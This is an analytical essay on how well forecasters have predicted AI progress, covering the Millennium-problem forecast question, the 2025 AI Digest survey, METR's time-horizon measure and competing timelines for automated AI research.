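AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026 in the ordinary sense, but the question posed by Murphy and colleagues has stricter terms. They require credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI found a solution, or that people found one with substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five specialists must agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably would not have been made without AI. If no such reports exist by the deadline, the answer is no.

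The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it, according to its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018). Even counted from OpenAI's announcement in September 2026, the two years would end after the 2027 deadline. The institute could say earlier that it regards a proof as correct, and LEAP's wording arguably allows that to count. But its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the Riemann prize, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Any award would have to wait for formal verification, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), although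 the Lean community has already certified the proof.

The superforecaster Dan Mayland, one of Murphy's co-authors, noticed the two-year rule. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the rule let him put the chance for 2027 at 2 percent. He gave 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040, partly because of Hassabis's statement.

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If the 2027 question resolves as no, Mayland's 2 percent scores 0.0004 and the median expert's 10 percent scores 0.01, both excellent. If it resolves as yes, they score 0.96 and 0.81, both terrible. The official result will therefore depend largely on how the institute that runs a prize handles its paperwork, and will be little evidence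 of who understood AI.

The rule explains only part of the gap between the experts' forecast and the outcome. On the strictest reading, their 20 percent chance for 2030 applied to solutions published by the end of 2028. Interpolating linearly between their answers for 2030 and 2040 gives an even chance by about mid-2038, which would mean a solution published by mid-2036, about ten years after the first one appeared. Still, about one in ten events given a 10 percent chance should happen, so a single surprise can't prove that the forecast was bad.

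### Forecasts for 2025

A larger set of forecasts came from a survey that the group AI Digest ran for 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. These people were hardly typical, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
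|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended problems in machine learning, where human experts score 1 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
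| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was very close on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. Some of this accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2 percent to about 24 percent. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30 percent below the final result, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10 percent above it, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

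The survey also let people give a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. For three of the tests, 86 to 87 percent of the ranges contained the result, so those forecasters were slightly underconfident. For revenue, only 58 percent did. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

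People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test scores slightly less accurately than the others, by a margin small enough to be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think the tests have little to do with replacing workers. A forecaster's accuracy about next year's scores is therefore weak evidence that they are right about when human-level machines will arrive.

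### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and AI, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd reckoned that someone would have done well to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

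FrontierMath is the clearest case of forecasts being too low. When LEAP first asked about it in 2025, the best score was 19 percent. The median expert expected 75 percent by 2030, and only 23 percent of experts expected 90 percent or more by then. Models reached 94 percent in September 2026. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted 32 percent by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecast, but models passed it within months.

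At the start of 2025, AI Digest's volunteers predicted a score of 40 percent for the end of the year, which was more accurate than the forecast a panel of distinguished experts made later. The volunteers followed AI closely, but they also started from OpenAI's figure of about 24 percent for o3, whereas Epoch AI measured 18.7 percent. The higher starting point may have helped them as much as any better judgment.

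Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances unusually fast, put the largest company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

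Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. On many tests the score multiplies at first, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent. A forecast that adds the same number of points each year will be far too low. Cotra's Biological Anchors erred in a similar way, mostly because it assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly than they did.

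### How much a fast period can prove

All these misses in one direction suggest a bias, but they are less independent than they look. If ten unrelated forecasts each have an even chance of being too low, the chance that all ten are too low is about one in a thousand. If a single cause decides all ten together, the chance is one in two. Mathematics scores, programming scores and company revenue all depend partly on how fast models improve, so the 2025 forecasts are closer to one test than to a dozen.

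The timing of the scoring also adds a bias. Anyone who scores long-range forecasts in 2026 can include an event that has already happened, such as the solution of a Millennium problem, but must wait to score one that hasn't. Events that happen early are therefore scored first, the reverse of what Armstrong and Sotala faced in 2012. It is too early to say, for example, whether LEAP's median expert was too cautious in expecting drugs discovered with AI to make up 5 percent of the sales of recently approved drugs in 2030 and 25 percent in 2040. Forecasts with a fixed date, such as those for the end of 2025, avoid this problem, and their errors were more mixed.

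Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none. They overestimated how much AI would worry the American public. The evidence that people underestimate AI progress is strongest for abilities that tests can measure, so it would be a mistake to shift every AI forecast earlier by the same amount.

A reasonable correction for the next year or two is to give the recent fast trend more weight than most people did in 2025. This could still fail if the trend breaks, as chip forecasts did when forecasters relied on the two-year doubling for too long. Todd reports that forecasts corrected for these mistakes at the end of 2025 were more accurate, though they have been tested for less than a year.

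## What forecasters now expect and why they differ

Forecasts of when machines will exceed people at research now range from 2027 to well after 2040. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and they are also forecasting different events. Some forecasts cover only AI research, while others cover nearly all human work.

### The current forecasts

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had achieved its "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company may miss that date. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collects broader predictions from company leaders. In 2025 Altman thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people at most intellectual work, would probably arrive before Donald Trump's term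 ends in January 2029. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now gives one of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. AI meets their definition when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This threshold is slightly lower than the whole-field one, because a company could prefer AI researchers to human ones and still do better with both. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

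This forecast depends heavily on METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had given that speedup less than a 4 percent chance. They then tried several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods use the same speedup or Anthropic's own reports about its work, so they are not independent. At the low end of METR's range, AI would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and there would be much less reason to bring the forecast forward.

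Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, makes separate forecasts of when AI will be intelligent enough for 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and how long employers will take to use it. Experts on the LEAP panel gave a 23 percent chance to a rapid-progress scenario in which, by 2030, AI "collapses years-long research into days and weeks" and independently develops cures for cancer.

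| Event | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, September 2026 | Goal of March 2028 | Whole project, in AI research |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 | Nearly whole field, in AI research |
| The same | Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Nearly whole field, in AI research |
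| 99% automation of AI research | METR, February 2026 | About 2032 | Nearly whole field, in AI research |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | Whole field, in nearly all fields |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander, undated | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Whole field, in most fields |
| Rapid progress | LEAP experts, 2025 | 23% by 2030 | Whole project, in several fields |
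| AGI | Users of the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, spring 2025 | Most likely about 2027, median 2031 | Unclear |

The last row gives two dates because the most likely year can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance of happening in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 8 percent in 2030 and the rest later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total passes 50 percent. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the group published new dates at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* described a delay of about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said his forecast had already been later than 2027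 and was now "a bit longer still".

### Every task or every occupation

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace's team asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that for any job, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. They told the researchers to consider what was feasible in both cases, not what employers would adopt.

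| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 50 percent date for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks. It should be no later, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The researchers may have pictured a few narrow tasks when they read "task" and a surgeon or a teacher when they read "occupation". Whatever the reason, at least one of the dates can't be a considered view of when machines will surpass people. The date for occupations also moved by 48 years from one annual survey to the next, which suggests that few of the researchers had a firm opinion about it.

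This makes it easy to quote the survey selectively. In a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a critic of company leaders' predictions cites 2116 as the date AI experts expect. Citing 2047 would have made the contrast with those predictions much weaker.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Many current forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes people. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results,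 in which the agent's chance of success falls as task length increases, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance at every task of that length. The professionals came to each task with little background, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee, not by someone who knows the project.

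Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* that the horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023.

The 12-hour figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find where success falls to half, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to time because somebody has to spend days or weeks completing each one. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that METR has relatively few long tasks, and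 that their human times are more often guessed than measured.

METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models' ability on tasks that a program can check kept growing exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

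In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are artificial because a program scores them, no other agents are involved and few mistakes have lasting consequences. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. The timing objection affects the level of the trend more than its slope. If people who knew the project would need only a third of the measured time for every task, the 12-hour horizon would really be four hours. At a four-month doubling time, that would delay any forecast by about six months. The error would matter more if it grew with task length, because the doubling time would then be wrong too.

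### From a time horizon to a date

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a task a machine must be able to complete before it can replace a researcher or programmer. If the horizon starts at *h* and must reach *H*, with a doubling time of *d*, the wait is *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*). The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours:

| Horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 6.5 months |
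|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | May 2027 | November 2027 | March 2028 |
| One working year | July 2028 | June 2029 | February 2030 |
| Three working years | February 2029 | March 2030 | December 2030 |

The AI Futures Project made almost exactly this kind of change in April. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon from three years to one. These changes move the date in the table from March 2030 to July 2028. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

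The starting value also matters. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 alone runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at a four-month doubling time.

The forecasters disagree most about whether the doubling time will stay constant. If it starts at four months and stays there, the horizon reaches a working year in about 30 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, that falls to about 22 months. Because these shrinking intervals add up to 40 months, the horizon would also pass any length, even a thousand years, within that time. If each doubling takes 10 percent longer, reaching a working year takes 41 months. In METR's test of the AI Futures Project's model, changing this one assumption could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Past measurements can't show which assumption is right, because METR has few reliable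 ones for long horizons, where the difference would show.

By August the AI Futures Project doubted that any particular time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, and gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, a gain of 100%. He assumed that this gain would double every five months and that an automated coder would make programming 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Growing from 100% to 1,900% takes about 21 months, which gives May 2028. But he thought the current gain could be as low as 4%, which would move the date to spring 2030. This method defines the endpoint more clearly than the time horizon does, but its starting value is much less certain.

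### Benchmarks and real work

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that all these extrapolations start too high. He compared them with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. His measure was the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. For the same models, an estimate based on benchmark scores was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

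Some of this gap may come from requiring 80 percent success. Naam answers critics who object that some real tasks are impossible. If 15 percent of tasks fail whatever their length, for example because the agent lacks access to a file, the agent must complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. It may be that reliable only on very short tasks. A required success rate nearer to half is less sensitive to such failures, and OpenAI's agents already succeed at almost half of two-to-four-hour tasks.

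Naam also argues that ability on real work is growing much more slowly than the forecasts assume. OpenAI's success rates are evidence against this. Its agents succeeded more often in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, unless the choice of tasks explains the rise. If ability on real work lags 33-fold behind ability on benchmarks but improves at the same pace, it is five doublings behind, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. A 20-month delay would be a serious correction to a forecast of 2027 but a minor one to a forecast of 2040.

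Researchers also disagree about how suddenly AI gains new abilities. METR's results suggest that models go from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) presents research that instead finds steady gains across many tasks at once. It also notes that AI still failed at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects.

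If a machine's odds of success at a task double every four months, it goes from 10 percent success to 90 percent in about two years. If the odds double every 18 months, this takes nine and a half years. With such steady gains, machines would be useful for a task long before anyone could rely on them, and two forecasters could name very different years simply because one required 50 percent success and the other 90.

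### Who makes the forecasts

Forecasters differ in what they know and in what they have to gain. Leaders of AI companies see new models before the public does, and their predictions have recently been more accurate than most. They also need investors to believe the next model will be worth its cost. Sceptics can have something to gain too. Marc Benioff, who compared the excitement about AGI to hypnosis, runs Salesforce, a software company whose products AI agents might replace.

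The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause, so early dates help its case. But it moved its dates later at the end of 2025, when progress seemed slower than in its scenario, which is some evidence that it follows the data. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR's funding comes mainly from private philanthropies and free computing credits from the AI companies. The AI Futures Project has its office one floor above METR's. Many people who predict the early arrival of machine researchers know one another and read the same few measurements, so even if they are all honest, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

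Surveys reach a wider group but select it in other ways. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who publish AI research, most of whom have no access to the companies' unreleased models and no record as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute chose LEAP's experts partly because policymakers would be inclined to consult them, a criterion that doesn't require a record of accurate forecasts. LEAP also includes superforecasters, who have such a record, though mostly on other subjects. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups usually give similar forecasts, and that the experts tend to expect more progress where they differ.

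### Fields that fall years apart

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how AI would develop might be unable to give one date for when it will surpass human scientists, because the date could differ by field. If machines surpassed mathematicians in 2027, chip engineers in 2033 and medical researchers in 2045, each year would be correct for its own field. METR expects time horizons on all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If time horizons double every four months, a thousandfold difference between two fields takes more than three years to close, and if they double every six and a half months, it takes more than five. Waiting for experiments would widen the gap further.

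The date by which machines surpass people in "all" or "every" field depends on the slowest field, so it is later than the date for most fields. Suppose machines have an 80 percent chance of surpassing people by 2035 in each of ten fields. The chance that they do so in all ten is also 80 percent if one cause decides every field, but only 11 percent if the fields are independent. The true chance is probably somewhere in between, because better models help in every field but each field has its own obstacles. Forecasters who expect AI researchers to remove those obstacles quickly, as Lifland and colleagues do, treat the fields as closely linked. One LEAP expert expected instead that there could be thousands of bottlenecks, which people would notice only after everything else had sped up. Because of this disagreement, two forecasters who expect the same progress in AI research can give dates decades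 apart.

### Questions that time can settle

Amodei's prediction of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" is a poor forecast because it doesn't specify which things count, how much better the AI must be or who decides. It could cover a machine that outperforms most people at each task but no specialist at their own job, which would leave scientists ahead in their fields. Its deadline could be the start of 2026 or the end of 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses a similar prediction by the company and notes that some statements sound like a probability above 50 percent and others don't. It also warns that outsiders might have to wait to find out whether the prediction came true if Anthropic kept its best models to itself.

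A bet described in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* is much better designed. Diego Basch bet the group $100 at even odds that AI would not reach its "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. The milestone and deadline are fixed, and both sides have agreed on a judge, Guillermo Rauch. The even odds show that each side thought its own chance of winning was at least 50 percent. Rauch may still have to decide a close case without access to the companies' internal information.

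In late 2025, the median expert surveyed by LEAP expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, by solving five of 15 problems. The forecast was precise and easy to check, but such a small test is weak evidence of whether machines can do research.

For whole projects, a forecaster could ask whether an AI agent will be able to match at least 10 of 20 unpublished papers by the end of 2028. An independent body would choose the papers in advance from several fields and repeat Kirgis and colleagues' test on them, allowing three months for each. Reviewers would then compare each of the agent's papers with the original, without knowing which was which. The question would also need a rule for how to settle it if a government halts AI development or no company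 lets its best model take part. Otherwise a "no" could mean either that the agents weren't good enough or that nobody had tested them.
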